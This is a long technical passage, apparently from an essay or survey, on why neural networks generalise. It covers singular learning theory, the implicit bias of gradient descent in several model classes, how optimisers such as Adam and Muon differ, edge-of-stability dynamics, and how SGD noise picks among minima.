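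Skalse replied that the criticism was essentially that the theory doesn't answer the second question, and agreed that restating the question in terms of λ and ν is not trivial. Skalse and Murfet differ mainly on what to study next, since Skalse expects more from the parameter-function map. Murfet conceded that some introductions to the theory could mislead readers, and that he had met people who thought it had answered the second question. He thinks the theory is mostly useful for explaining sudden changes during training, and Skalse also expects it to help there. Skalse in turn called the polynomial example artificial, and thinks that low λ almost certainly goes with simplicity in neural networks.

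A function that a smaller network can compute tends to have a lower λ in a larger one. For example, if a network with three hidden units generated the data and a network with four is learning them, the fourth unit can be spare or duplicate another. This extra freedom lowers λ, but it disappears if fitting the data requires all four units. Skalse objects that this explains good generalisation only if small networks describe the real world well, which is an assumption rather than a theorem.

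Skalse's own explanation has a similar gap. Its first claim is that a neural network's parameter-function map sends exponentially more parameter settings to simple functions than to complex ones. Its second is that SGD behaves roughly like random sampling from the settings that fit the data. A commenter replied that half of the first claim, that complex functions get little volume, is true of almost any simple map. If a function takes up a fraction 2^(−k) of parameter space, we can pick it out with about k bits by halving the space k times, so its shortest description is at most about k bits longer than the description of the map. A function that needs 1,000 bits more than the map can therefore take up at most a fraction of about 2^(−1000).

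The argument does not imply the converse, because a simple function can still have a small volume. Skalse's polynomial model, for example, obeys the bound but gives the constant function very little volume. The commenter argued that we need to explain why neural networks give very little volume to fewer useful simple functions than other models do.

### From the posterior to a training run

Everything so far concerns a learner that samples from the posterior, and SGD may not do that. The two-weight network is a simple case where the results differ. The prior is a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1, and the starting weights are drawn from the same distribution. On the positive branch of the hyperbola, with enough data, the posterior spreads x around 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.05, while the end points of gradient flow have a standard deviation of about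 0.005. Every point on the curve has λ = ½, so λ does not predict either number. The difference is harmless in this network because all the minima compute the same function.

Critics and defenders of singular learning theory do not split neatly over how closely gradient descent resembles Bayesian sampling. Skalse, a critic, thinks the two are close enough that the difference does not matter much. Murfet said in 2023 that he probably saw a bigger difference. Vaintrob thought many people underestimated it, and gave the example of networks that can learn modular addition but sometimes memorise their training examples instead. Skalse replied that memorising solutions also have some posterior weight, so a Bayesian sampler would occasionally find them too, and asked whether SGD finds them more often than a Bayesian sampler would. Answering that would require comparing how often each method finds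 them.

In the 2026 exchange, the defender of the theory predicted that the posterior weights of different regions will govern the statistics of SGD runs "to a significant degree", but said that the work to show this remains to be done. A commenter on *My impression of singular learning theory* was more doubtful. The commenter could easily see why SGD would end up in wide regions of low loss, but knew of no mechanism that would draw it to the points where several such regions intersect.

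Even if the posterior put nearly all its weight on one good function, training would have to find it. The posterior comes from an integral over all of parameter space, whereas each step of gradient descent uses only the slope at the current point. In Huang's experiment with a 17-unit teacher and student, a Bayesian learner with unlimited data would put all its weight on the global minima, but gradient flow reached a global minimum in only 13% of runs.

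This search problem is even harder to understand when training succeeds. Solomonoff induction, an idealised form of Bayesian learning, considers every program and gives shorter ones more prior weight. It would eventually learn any computable pattern, but no computer can run it, and even approximations take exponentially long. Neural networks sometimes find compact procedures anyway. When small networks learn modular addition, they can first memorise the training examples and then, long after the training loss is very small, switch to a trigonometric method that also works on new examples. Both solutions fit the training data almost perfectly. A local expansion around the memorising solution may show that it is less degenerate than the trigonometric one, but it does not show whether a downhill path connects the two or how long SGD would take to follow it.

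## Which solution does gradient descent pick when the path can be worked out?

For some models, we can work out the path gradient descent takes and prove where it ends. These models are much simpler than the networks people use, but they show how the starting point, the architecture and the update rule each affect which solution gradient descent reaches.

### Linear models with squared loss

Take a model with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and one training example, with input (1, 2) and target 5. The exact fits form the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. The loss is ½(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)², and its gradient is

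(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5) · (1, 2)

The direction (1, 2) stays fixed while the error in the first bracket changes during training, so every step moves the weights along (1, 2). This direction is perpendicular to the line of exact fits, so the run ends at the point on the line nearest to its start. From (0, 0), the end point has the form (c, 2c), so 5c = 5 and the run ends at (1, 2). From (3, 0), it has the form (3 + c, 2c), so 3 + 5c = 5 and the run ends at (3.4, 0.8).

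The proof for any number of examples is almost the same. Let the rows of a matrix A be the training inputs and let y hold the targets. The gradient is proportional to Aᵀ(Aw − y), which is a weighted sum of the inputs, so the total displacement from the start w₀ to the end point w∞ is also a weighted sum of the inputs. If w is any other exact fit, then A(w − w∞) = 0, which means that w − w∞ is perpendicular to every input and hence to the displacement. By Pythagoras,

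‖w − w₀‖² = ‖w∞ − w₀‖² + ‖w − w∞‖²

so w is further from the start than w∞. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026), in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, prove the same result with Lagrange multipliers. A run from zero ends at the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, known as the minimum-norm solution.

The argument holds for any step size, as long as the run converges to an exact fit. It also covers SGD, because the gradient on a batch is a weighted sum of the inputs in that batch. The solution depends on the starting point w₀ because training never changes the part of w₀ that is perpendicular to all the inputs. In the example, 2w₁ − w₂ is 6 at (3, 0) and still 6 at (3.4, 0.8), so it is conserved, like x² − y² in the two-weight network.

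### Classification and the maximum margin

A linear classifier can predict a label of +1 or −1 from the sign of w·x. The usual logistic loss for each example is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the label times w·x. If the data are separable, some w gets every label right, and making that w longer reduces the loss. The loss is still positive for every finite w, so it has no minimum. The weights therefore grow forever under gradient descent, and the question is which direction they grow in.

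A small example has an exact answer. Multiply each input by its label, and suppose that this gives (1, 0) and (0, 2). With the simpler loss e^(−m), the total loss is e^(−w₁) + e^(−2w₂), and gradient flow from zero gives

w₁ = log(1 + t)

w₂ = ½ log(1 + 4t)

| Time t | Loss | w₂/w₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 0.00125 | 0.600 |
| 10⁶ | 0.00000125 | 0.550 |
| 10¹² | 1.25 × 10⁻¹² | 0.525 |

The ratio tends to ½, so the direction tends to that of (1, ½). This direction maximises the margin, which is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest example. It is called the maximum-margin solution, and a support vector machine computes the same one.

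Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that this happens for every separable dataset, from any start, if the step size is small enough and the loss has an exponential tail, as the logistic loss does. The weights after t steps are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the shortest vector with m ≥ 1 on every example, and ρ stays bounded for almost all datasets. The gradient weights each example by roughly e^(−m). As w grows, the examples with the smallest m dominate the sum, so the weights end up as a positive combination of the examples nearest to the boundary. That is the condition that defines ŵ.

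The starting weights affect only ρ, which becomes negligible next to log t. In the example, starting with w₂ = 3 changes the ratio at t = 1,000 from 0.600 to 0.607, and the difference disappears as t grows. The final direction of a linear classifier's weights therefore doesn't depend on where they started, unlike the solution a linear model reaches with squared loss.

The direction converges very slowly, though. The loss falls in proportion to 1/t, but the error in the direction falls only in proportion to 1/log t, so halving that error requires squaring the number of steps. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this is why a classifier can keep getting more accurate on new data long after it has got every training label right, even while its loss on held-out data rises.

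### Homogeneous networks

*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extends part of this result to deep networks. A network is homogeneous of order L if multiplying all its parameters by any c > 0 multiplies its output by c^L. A ReLU network with L layers and no bias terms is homogeneous of order L. Again, only the direction of the parameter vector affects the predicted labels, so Lyu and Li define the normalised margin as the smallest m on the training set divided by ‖θ‖^L.

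They prove that once the training loss is low enough to guarantee that every training example is classified correctly, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases, and the gap between it and the exact margin tends to zero. Every direction that the parameters approach satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for maximising the margin. Roughly, no small change of direction increases the margin to first order. The proof covers gradient flow for ReLU networks, but it covers gradient descent with finite steps only for smooth networks.

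The KKT conditions leave much more open than the linear theorem does. Consider a network with two parameters and output u₁³x₁ + u₂³x₂, which is homogeneous of order 3, and a single training example, (2, 1), with label +1. If we measure time so that the common factor in the gradient drops out, gradient flow gives

du₁/ds = 6u₁²

du₂/ds = 3u₂²

Each parameter would become infinite at a finite s, and the one that does so first determines the direction. From (0.2, 0.3), u₁ grows without limit while u₂ stops at 1.2, so the direction tends to (1, 0), which has a normalised margin of 2. From (0.1, 0.3), u₂ grows without limit while u₁ stops at 0.3, so the direction tends to (0, 1), which has a normalised margin of only 1. Both directions satisfy the KKT conditions, but they give opposite labels to the new input (1, −1). The starting point therefore still affects which direction this network reaches,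 and training can converge to one with half the best possible margin.

In 2025, Cai and colleagues extended the KKT result to networks that are only approximately homogeneous, including some with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Their theorem also requires the loss to already be below a threshold that depends on how far the network is from being homogeneous.

Convergence in practice is as slow as the linear theory suggests. Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. After 10,000 passes through the data at a constant learning rate, the normalised margin was about 0.00018 and still rising. When they instead increased the learning rate as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012, with a training loss below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰. Training with ordinary settings can therefore stop far from the limit the theorem describes.

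### Diagonal networks and the size of the starting weights

A diagonal linear network also computes a linear function β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + ..., but it builds each coefficient from trainable weights, here as βᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ². It can represent every linear function, so it differs from ordinary least squares only in the path gradient descent takes.

Train such a network on the same example, with input (1, 2) and target 5, and start every u and v at the same value α, so that both coefficients start at zero. Under gradient flow, each weight grows or shrinks at a rate proportional to its own size, and as a result

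β₁ = α²(e^s − e^(−s))

β₂ = α²(e^(2s) − e^(−2s))

where s increases from zero until β₁ + 2β₂ = 5. Solving this equation for different α gives:

| Starting weight α | End point (β₁, β₂) |
|---|---|
| 10 | (1.00, 2.00) |
| 1 | (0.92, 2.04) |
| 0.1 | (0.16, 2.42) |
| 0.01 | (0.016, 2.49) |

With large α, a tiny s is enough. Both coefficients then grow almost linearly, in the ratio 1 to 2, and end at the minimum-norm solution. With small α, the weights must grow many times over, and the second coefficient's growth factor is the square of the first's. At α = 0.1, u₁² grows 16-fold and u₂² grows 242-fold, so gradient descent ends close to (0, 2.5), a sparse solution, meaning one with few nonzero coefficients.

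For data of any size, Bartolomaeus and Rauhut cite a theorem that gradient flow ends at the exact fit with the smallest value of

Σ α² q(βᵢ/α²), with q(z) = 2 − √(z² + 4) + z arsinh(z/2)

When |z| is small, q(z) is close to z²/4, so a large α leads to the exact fit with the smallest sum of squares. When |z| is large, q(z) is roughly |z| log |z|. Each term is then approximately |βᵢ| log(1/α²) plus smaller terms, so as α shrinks, the end point approaches the exact fit with the smallest ℓ₁ norm (the sum of absolute values).

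The bias towards sparse solutions helps only when the data have the right structure. Minimising the ℓ₁ norm is a standard method for finding sparse solutions, and Chou, Maly and Rauhut (2026), in *Compressive Sensing*, explain when it works. The method is certain to recover true coefficients with at most s nonzero entries if and only if every nonzero vector z with Az = 0 has less total absolute weight on any s coordinates than on the rest. The example fails this test for s = 1, because z = (2, −1) has more weight on its first coordinate than on its second. If the true coefficients were (5, 0), a small start would lead to (0, 2.5), which is equally sparse but has its nonzero entry in the wrong place.

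Until recently, most of these results were for gradient flow. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut prove that gradient descent with finite steps also converges, and that it ends exactly where gradient flow would end from a slightly different start. The shift in the start is at most proportional to the largest step size. An earlier analysis of networks with many layers required exponentially small steps. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut's analysis also covers SGD.

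The shift is easy to see in the simpler version with βᵢ = uᵢ². If both coefficients start at 0.01, gradient flow ends at (0.156, 2.422), while gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 ends at (0.173, 2.414). Gradient flow would also end at (0.173, 2.414) if the coefficients started at (0.0089, 0.0064). The finite steps therefore have the same effect as starting gradient flow from smaller coefficients, but the reduction is greater for the second coefficient, and the result is slightly less sparse. The size of the shift depends on the whole path, so the theorem can only bound the end point in advance, not give its exact position.

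### Matrix factorisation and the limits of norms

Factorising a matrix W as W₂W₁ and training both factors is the matrix version of a diagonal network, with the singular values of W in place of the coefficients. A matrix with few nonzero singular values has low rank. In 2017, Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that gradient flow from very small weights finds the exact fit with the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values).

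Razin and Cohen proved in 2020 that no norm can describe the bias in general. They considered a 2×2 matrix with three known entries:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | a (unknown) | 1 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 0 |

Every value of a fits the data, and a = 0 gives the smallest nuclear norm. The determinant of an exact fit is a × 0 − 1 × 1 = −1 for every a.

If the factors start balanced, meaning W₂ᵀW₂ = W₁W₁ᵀ, gradient flow keeps them balanced, and the determinant of W can never change sign. If the determinant starts positive, as it does in half of all symmetric random starts, it stays positive, so the run can never reach an exact fit, though it can come arbitrarily close. When each known entry is within 0.01 of its target, a positive determinant requires a to be at least 0.99²/0.01 ≈ 98 in absolute value. As the loss tends to zero, the absolute value of a therefore tends to infinity,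 and so does every norm of the matrix.

Rank describes the path better. The matrix with rows (100, 1) and (1, 0.01) has rank 1 and almost fits the data, and W approaches matrices of this kind as its second singular value tends to zero. Razin and Cohen therefore suggested thinking of the bias as a preference for low rank. However, the rank of W never falls below 2, so low rank describes only the limit.

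### ReLU regression

With a ReLU unit, each update is still a weighted sum of the training inputs, but only of those on which the unit is active. The result therefore depends on when the unit becomes active or inactive on each example.

*How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (Lai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews how the ReLU activation changes the minimum-norm result. In 2021, Vardi and Shamir showed that no general rule of this kind exists, using a counterexample with one ReLU unit and three examples in three dimensions. They could prove only that the end point is at most twice as far from the start as the nearest solution. However, Boursier and colleagues proved in 2022 that gradient flow does reach the minimum-norm solution when all the inputs are perpendicular to each other.

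Real inputs are rarely exactly perpendicular, but random inputs with very many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. For such inputs and one or two ReLU units, Lai and colleagues prove that, with high probability, gradient descent ends close to the minimum-norm solution. Its distance from that solution is of order √(n/Λ), where n is the number of examples and Λ is the total variance of the input features. With 100 examples and a million features of variance 1, this is about 0.01, up to a constant factor.

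The proof works because the set of active examples soon stops changing, after which training is effectively linear. Lai and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same order, so the two solutions are close but not identical. For features of equal variance, the theorem requires the number of dimensions to be much larger than n². Ordinary image or text datasets do not meet this condition.

### Quadratic networks

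*Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues, 2026) studies networks whose hidden units square their input and whose output is the average of those units' outputs. The teacher is a network of the same kind. "One-pass" means that SGD uses each example only once. With a small learning rate and inputs of very high dimension, training follows gradient flow on the population loss.

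Rotating the weight vectors of the hidden units into one another does not change such a network's output, so the solutions form a continuous set. Bocchi and colleagues find that training consistently reaches the solution closest to its random starting point, because a conserved quantity prevents it from moving along the set.

The simplest case has one input and two units. The output is ½(w₁² + w₂²)x². If the target is x², the solutions form the circle w₁² + w₂² = 2. The gradient always points along the radius, so the ratio w₁/w₂ never changes. Starting from (0.6, 0.8), gradient descent ends at (0.85, 1.13), the point on the circle nearest to the start.

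Gradient flow need not reach the nearest solution in the two-weight network, even though the network's output is also quadratic. The output xy equals ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)², so one of the squares has a negative sign. The symmetry of the hyperbola rescales the weights, which can change distances, unlike the rotational symmetry of the circle.

In Bocchi and colleagues' networks, adding extra units created many more solutions but sped up training only modestly. Training first spends a long time on a plateau, where each unit aligns with the teacher almost independently of the others.

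### Very wide networks

We can also work out the path for a general network if its parameters hardly move. Expand the network's output f around the starting parameters θ₀:

f(θ; x) ≈ f(θ₀; x) + ∇f(θ₀; x) · (θ − θ₀)

The right-hand side is linear in θ, so the least-squares proof applies, with the gradient vector ∇f(θ₀; x) in place of the input. Gradient descent on this linear model therefore converges to the θ nearest θ₀ that fits the training data exactly. The fitted model's predictions depend on the gradient vectors only through their dot products for pairs of inputs, which form the neural tangent kernel (NTK).

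This local expansion around the starting point predicts the end point as long as training stays where the expansion is accurate. Lyu and Li cite several papers from 2018 and 2019 which show that training does stay there for sufficiently wide networks with suitable initialisation, and that gradient descent reaches a global minimum near the starting point.

In the diagonal network with α = 10, no weight changes by more than about 0.5%, so the expansion is accurate and correctly predicts the minimum-norm solution. With α = 0.1, u₂ grows from 0.1 to about 1.56, and the expansion fails.

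Width has a similar effect, depending on how we scale the output. Suppose a network adds up m hidden units and divides by √m. The gradient of the output with respect to each unit's weights is then of order 1/√m, and the gradient over all m units has a norm of order 1. To change the output by 1, the parameters must move a total distance of about 1, which is only about 1/√m per unit. With 10,000 units, each one moves by roughly 0.01. As m goes to infinity, the hidden units keep the features they had at random initialisation, and only the way the network combines them changes.

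Dividing by m instead makes the slopes smaller, so each unit must move by about 1 however large m is. This is the mean-field limit, in which theorists represent the network as a distribution of its units' weights and track how it changes. The features move during training, so the end point is no longer simply the nearest exact fit in a linear model.

The difference affects what a network can learn from a realistic amount of data. According to *generalization and infinite width*, a post about a paper co-written by Kaarel Hänni, networks in the standard limit need exponentially many examples to learn some functions that have many sequential steps, because only one linear layer can adapt to the labels. In the mean-field limit, a network can learn a function from polynomially many examples (in the number of inputs) whenever a network of polynomial width can. The proof concerns Bayesian learning,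 so it shows what the posterior can learn but not where SGD ends up. It also assumes bounded activation functions and random binary inputs, and its bounds become very poor as depth increases.

In a comment on *the paper that killed deep learning theory*, Vaintrob compared mean-field theory to classical mechanics and the NTK to quantum mechanics. Physicists often start from a classical solution and add quantum corrections. Vaintrob says that the NTK always expands around a trivial classical theory, whereas mean-field theory can start from nontrivial ones. Adding higher-order corrections to the NTK therefore leaves most of its poor generalisation in place. As an example, an earlier comment in the thread says that mean-field theory reproduces the trigonometric method that networks learn for modular addition, while the NTK does not, although the NTK accounts for some of the generalisation on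 MNIST.

Zhao similarly warns that a theorem about this regime may explain why a very wide network converges without explaining how it learns features.

### Different optimisers, different solutions

All these results depend on the update rule. Even for the single equation w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, common methods that start from zero end at different points:

| Method | End point | What it minimises |
|---|---|---|
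| Gradient descent | (1, 2) | Sum of squares |
| Coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the steepest slope | (0, 2.5) | Sum of absolute values |
| Adam | (1.67, 1.67) | Largest absolute value |

Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. In this example, the second gradient is always twice the first, and the division cancels the difference. Both weights then move by equal amounts, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that Adam adds to avoid dividing by zero. Soudry and colleagues point out that the optimiser also affects which solution training reaches in classification, where coordinate descent maximises a margin based on the ℓ₁ norm and Adam has a different bias again.

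Muon, a newer optimiser and a prominent alternative to Adam for large networks, treats each layer's weights as a matrix. Its idealised form, spectral gradient descent, sets all the nonzero singular values of the gradient matrix to 1. If w₁ and w₂ are the diagonal entries of a matrix, the gradient is a multiple of the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 2. The update replaces this with a multiple of the identity, so the method also ends at (1.67, 1.67). This solution has the smallest possible spectral norm (the matrix's largest singular value).

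Fan and colleagues proved in 2025 that, for separable classification, spectral gradient descent maximises the margin measured with the spectral norm. Many solutions can attain this maximum, so the theorem does not determine which one training reaches. In *Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent*, Braun, Hashimoto and Imaizumi (2026) work out which solution it reaches for a linear classifier of matrices and compare the result with ordinary gradient descent.

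Each input in their model is the sum of two matrices. One is a signal shared by all examples, and its sign gives the true label. The other is a "shortcut", a rank-one pattern specific to that example, which the classifier can use to memorise wrong labels. In one experiment, Braun and colleagues used 100 training examples and flipped each label with probability 0.45. Both methods fitted every label, including the wrong ones, after a single update.

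The arrangement of the shortcuts determined which method did better on new data. When the shortcuts all shared one direction, spectral gradient descent was nearly perfect and gradient descent was close to chance. When they pointed in many different directions, gradient descent did substantially better than spectral gradient descent.

The reversal for spectral gradient descent comes from the singular values. Shortcuts that share a direction add up to a matrix with only one nonzero singular value, so the memorised part of the classifier stays small. If the shortcuts point in different directions, their sum has 100 nonzero singular values, and the update raises all of them to 1. With this experiment's settings, Braun and colleagues' leading-order formulas give the signal a final strength of 1 when the shortcuts share a direction, but only about 0.003 when they don't. If the shortcuts are exactly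 perpendicular, the signal disappears from the limit.

When training stops also matters. Braun and colleagues prove that, in both arrangements, one step of spectral gradient descent can fit all the corrupted labels and still generalise well, while further training can lead to a much worse classifier. The theorems cover a linear classifier trained on all the data at once. Muon uses momentum and random batches to train deep networks, so it is unclear how far these results apply to it.

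## Where can training settle when steps are finite and gradients noisy?

A minimum that attracts gradient flow can repel gradient descent if the steps are large enough to overshoot it. Near a minimum, the loss along one Hessian eigenvector is about ½hu², where h is the curvature and u is the displacement. The slope is hu, so a step of size η changes u to

u − ηhu = (1 − ηh)u

The displacement shrinks only if 1 − ηh lies between −1 and 1, which for positive h means h < 2/η. If the curvature is higher, each step overshoots the minimum and lands further away on the other side. Sharpness is the largest curvature, so gradient descent can normally settle only at minima with sharpness below 2/η.

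In the two-weight network, gradient flow from (2, 0.1) ends at (2.06, 0.49), where the sharpness is 4.46. With η = 0.5, the sharpness limit is 4, so gradient descent can't stay there. Each step near that point multiplies a small displacement across the hyperbola by −1.23. From the same start, gradient descent instead jumps across the hyperbola a few times and settles at about (1.57, 0.64), where the sharpness is 2.88.

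The stability condition excludes the first of these points but does not single out the second, because every minimum on the positive branch with x between 0.52 and 1.93 has sharpness below 4. The run ends where it does because finite steps shrink x² − y², and the large errors in the first few steps cut it from 3.99 to 2.07.

### The edge of stability

Real networks often end much closer to the limit. Wu, Ma and E (2018), in *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning*, used gradient descent to train networks on 1,000 images each from FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. They measured the sharpness of the solutions, averaged over five random starts:

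| Step size η | Limit 2/η | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 200 | 53.5 | 198.9 |
| 0.05 | 40 | 39.3 | 39.8 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 19.6 | 19.8 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.9 | Diverged |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Diverged |

Gradient descent with small steps does not end at the flatter minima that larger steps find. To explain this, Wu and colleagues guessed that sharp minima might be more common.

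Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found a different reason by tracking the sharpness during training. While the sharpness is below 2/η, it tends to keep rising, which they call progressive sharpening. In one experiment, they trained a small tanh network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with η = 0.01, so 2/η was 200. When the sharpness passed 200, the weights began to oscillate along the top Hessian eigenvector, and the loss spiked about 215 steps later. On a quadratic loss, the weights would have diverged. Instead, the sharpness stayed at or just above 200 while the loss fell unevenly. They call this regime the edge of stability.

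Another run shows that the step size limits the sharpness. Cutting η from 2/200 to 2/300 after 6,000 steps made the sharpness immediately start rising again, until it reached the new limit of 300.

Avoiding the edge would be very slow. For a VGG image classifier on the full CIFAR-10 dataset, the sharpness along the gradient flow path rises from 6.3 to 2,227.6. To stay below the limit throughout, gradient descent would need η < 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps, whereas with η = 0.16 it finished in 329.

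The pattern held for eleven small architectures and a transformer trained on text. Very wide networks sharpen less. With cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, sharpness typically drops at the end of training.

Progressive sharpening and the stability limit together nearly determine the final network's sharpness, but sharpness is a single number. In the earlier example, the exact solutions form a set of 950,000 dimensions, and fixing the sharpness removes only one dimension.

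### What stops the sharpness from rising

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explain the edge of stability with the third-order term of the loss. Suppose the weights have moved a distance p along the top eigenvector v from a reference point with sharpness S. The gradient there is approximately

∇L + pSv + ½p²∇S

The second term makes the weights oscillate. The third term contains the gradient of the sharpness, so every step also moves the weights towards lower sharpness. This happens on both sides of the oscillation because p is squared in the third term.

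Let s be the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. In a simplified model, each step makes these changes:

p → −(1 + ηs)p

s → s + η(α − ½βp²)

Here α = −∇L·∇S is the rate at which descending the loss raises the sharpness, and β is the squared length of ∇S. While p is small, s grows. Once s is positive, p grows too, until ½βp² exceeds α and the sharpness starts to fall. Once the sharpness is below the limit, p shrinks and the cycle repeats.

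The two-weight network has only the stabilising part of this cycle. Oscillations reduce the sharpness, but nothing pushes it back up to 4, because the gradient, and therefore α, is zero on the hyperbola. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, note that the final sharpness is often further below the limit of 2/η in matrix factorisation and other well-understood problems than in neural networks. They therefore constructed a simple function for which gradient descent ends with sharpness just below 2/η, and proved why.

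### Central flows

The model of Damian and colleagues covers one unstable direction, but often several eigenvalues reach 2/η, and the oscillations can become chaotic. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, avoid this difficulty by predicting only the average path. If the oscillation has mean zero and variance σ², averaging the gradient above removes its second term and leaves

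dθ/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S)

The variance is still unknown. At the edge of stability, however, the sharpness stays near 2/η, and only one value of σ² keeps it exactly constant:

σ² = −2(∇L·∇S)/‖∇S‖²

For example, suppose the direction of steepest descent is (3, 4) and the gradient of the sharpness is (0, 2). Then σ² = 2 × 8/4 = 4, and the extra term is −½ × 4 × (0, 2) = (0, −4). The weights move along (3, 0), which lowers the loss without changing the sharpness. In general, the flow removes the part of the loss gradient that would push the sharpness past the limit. When every eigenvalue is below 2/η, the flow is ordinary gradient flow. When several eigenvalues are at the limit, a matrix of variances and covariances replaces σ².

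Cohen and colleagues tested the equations on a vision transformer trained on part of CIFAR-10 with η = 0.01. One eigenvalue reached 200 around step 2,900 and a second around step 3,600. The weights stayed close to the central flow throughout but moved far from the gradient flow path. The equations also predicted the size of the oscillations in each unstable direction and the smoothed loss curve. The predictions held on several other architectures.

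The derivation is informal and covers only full-batch training. Its predictions become less accurate as η grows. Large spikes in the loss can also make them inaccurate, which happens more often with cross-entropy than with squared error.

Unlike the stability condition, a central flow gives an end point for each starting point. It also separates two effects of a larger step size η, which moves the weights faster and confines them to flatter regions. But we still have to compute the path numerically, and the paper describes gradient descent as a way to approximate the flow that takes little computation.

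### When noise makes a minimum unstable

SGD can leave a minimum where gradient descent would stay. Wu and colleagues show this with one parameter x and two training examples, whose losses are

f₁ = min(x², 0.1(x − 1)²)

f₂ = min(x², 1.9(x − 1)²)

The average loss has two global minima, at x = 0 and x = 1, both with curvature 2. Both are stable for gradient descent with η = 0.7, because their curvature is below the limit of 2/η ≈ 2.86. Each step multiplies a small displacement from either minimum by 1 − 0.7 × 2 = −0.4.

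SGD uses one example at a time. This makes no difference at x = 0, where both examples have curvature 2. At x = 1 their curvatures are 0.2 and 3.8, so a step multiplies the displacement from x = 1 by either 0.86 or −1.66. One step of each kind makes the displacement about 1.43 times as large, and the run eventually escapes to x = 0.

For one parameter and a batch of one example, the mean squared displacement does not grow if

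(1 − ηa)² + η²s² ≤ 1

where a is the average curvature and s is the standard deviation of the curvature across examples, which Wu and colleagues call non-uniformity. At x = 1, a = 2 and s = 1.8, so the left-hand side is about 1.75. For many parameters and small batches of size B, they derive the approximate limits a ≤ 2/η and s ≤ √B/η. Reducing the batch size therefore excludes minima that fit some examples much more sharply than others, even if their overall sharpness is low.

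In their experiments, non-uniformity and sharpness were positively correlated, which may be why SGD also finds flatter minima than gradient descent. The theory does not predict this correlation. SGD also has no simple counterpart of the edge of stability. Cohen and colleagues found that the sharpness during SGD training need not settle at any fixed value, though larger steps and smaller batches lower it.

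The mean squared displacement can also be misleading, because a few extreme runs can dominate it. *Characterizing Dynamical Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Overparameterized Learning* (Chemnitz and Engel, 2025) gives an example in which each step multiplies the displacement by ⅓ or 2 with equal probability. The mean square roughly doubles at each step. But a typical run has about equal numbers of the two kinds of step, and one of each together multiply the displacement by ⅔, so almost every run converges.

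Their criterion therefore uses the average logarithm of the growth. Let Jₖ be the matrix that multiplies a small displacement at step k, restricted to directions that leave the set of minima. The Lyapunov exponent is

λ = lim (1/n) E[log ‖Jₙ···J₂J₁‖] as n → ∞

This λ is unrelated to the local learning coefficient. λ is ½ log(⅔) ≈ −0.20 in the example with factors ⅓ and 2, and about +0.18 at x = 1 in Wu and colleagues' example.

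Chemnitz and Engel prove that if λ is negative at a minimum, SGD has a positive probability of ending in every neighbourhood of that minimum. If λ is positive, the minimum has a neighbourhood where SGD has zero probability of ending. The proof covers regression with one output and batches of one example, and it excludes some special minima. It does not apply to classification with cross-entropy, where the loss never reaches zero. The theorem does not give the size of the positive probabilities, so SGD could be much more likely to end near one minimum with negative λ than near another.

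### Slow drift under label noise

Some noise keeps moving the weights after they reach a stable minimum. *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (Blanc, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) studies SGD that adds fresh random noise to the label at every step. Ordinary SGD stops at any solution that fits every example exactly, because every batch has zero gradient there, but with label noise the gradient is almost never zero.

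*Inverse design of implicit bias by symmetry, stochasticity and holomorphic parametrizations* (Aladrah, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) shows that each SGD step on the two-weight network multiplies x² − y² by 1 − η²g², where g is the derivative of the sampled loss with respect to the product xy. Noise of either sign shrinks this difference, so the weights drift towards (1, 1) or (−1, −1), the two flattest minima.

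This drift is much slower than the return to the hyperbola. With η = 0.1 and label noise of standard deviation 0.1, near (2.06, 0.49) the average error xy − 1 falls to a tenth of its starting value in about four steps. The difference x² − y² takes about 20,000 steps to fall by the same factor, or about 86,000 if we halve η. Under gradient flow, the end point on each branch depends on the start, but enough label noise removes that dependence.

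The same mechanism works in larger networks. Noise keeps pushing the weights off the set of minima, and the third-order term of the loss turns these displacements into a steady drift, much as it does at the edge of stability. Li, Wang and Arora (2021) explain the speed of this drift in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* The displacements are of order √η, so their squares are of order η. Each update is also scaled by η, so the weights move along the set by order η² per step and need about η⁻² steps to go any fixed distance.

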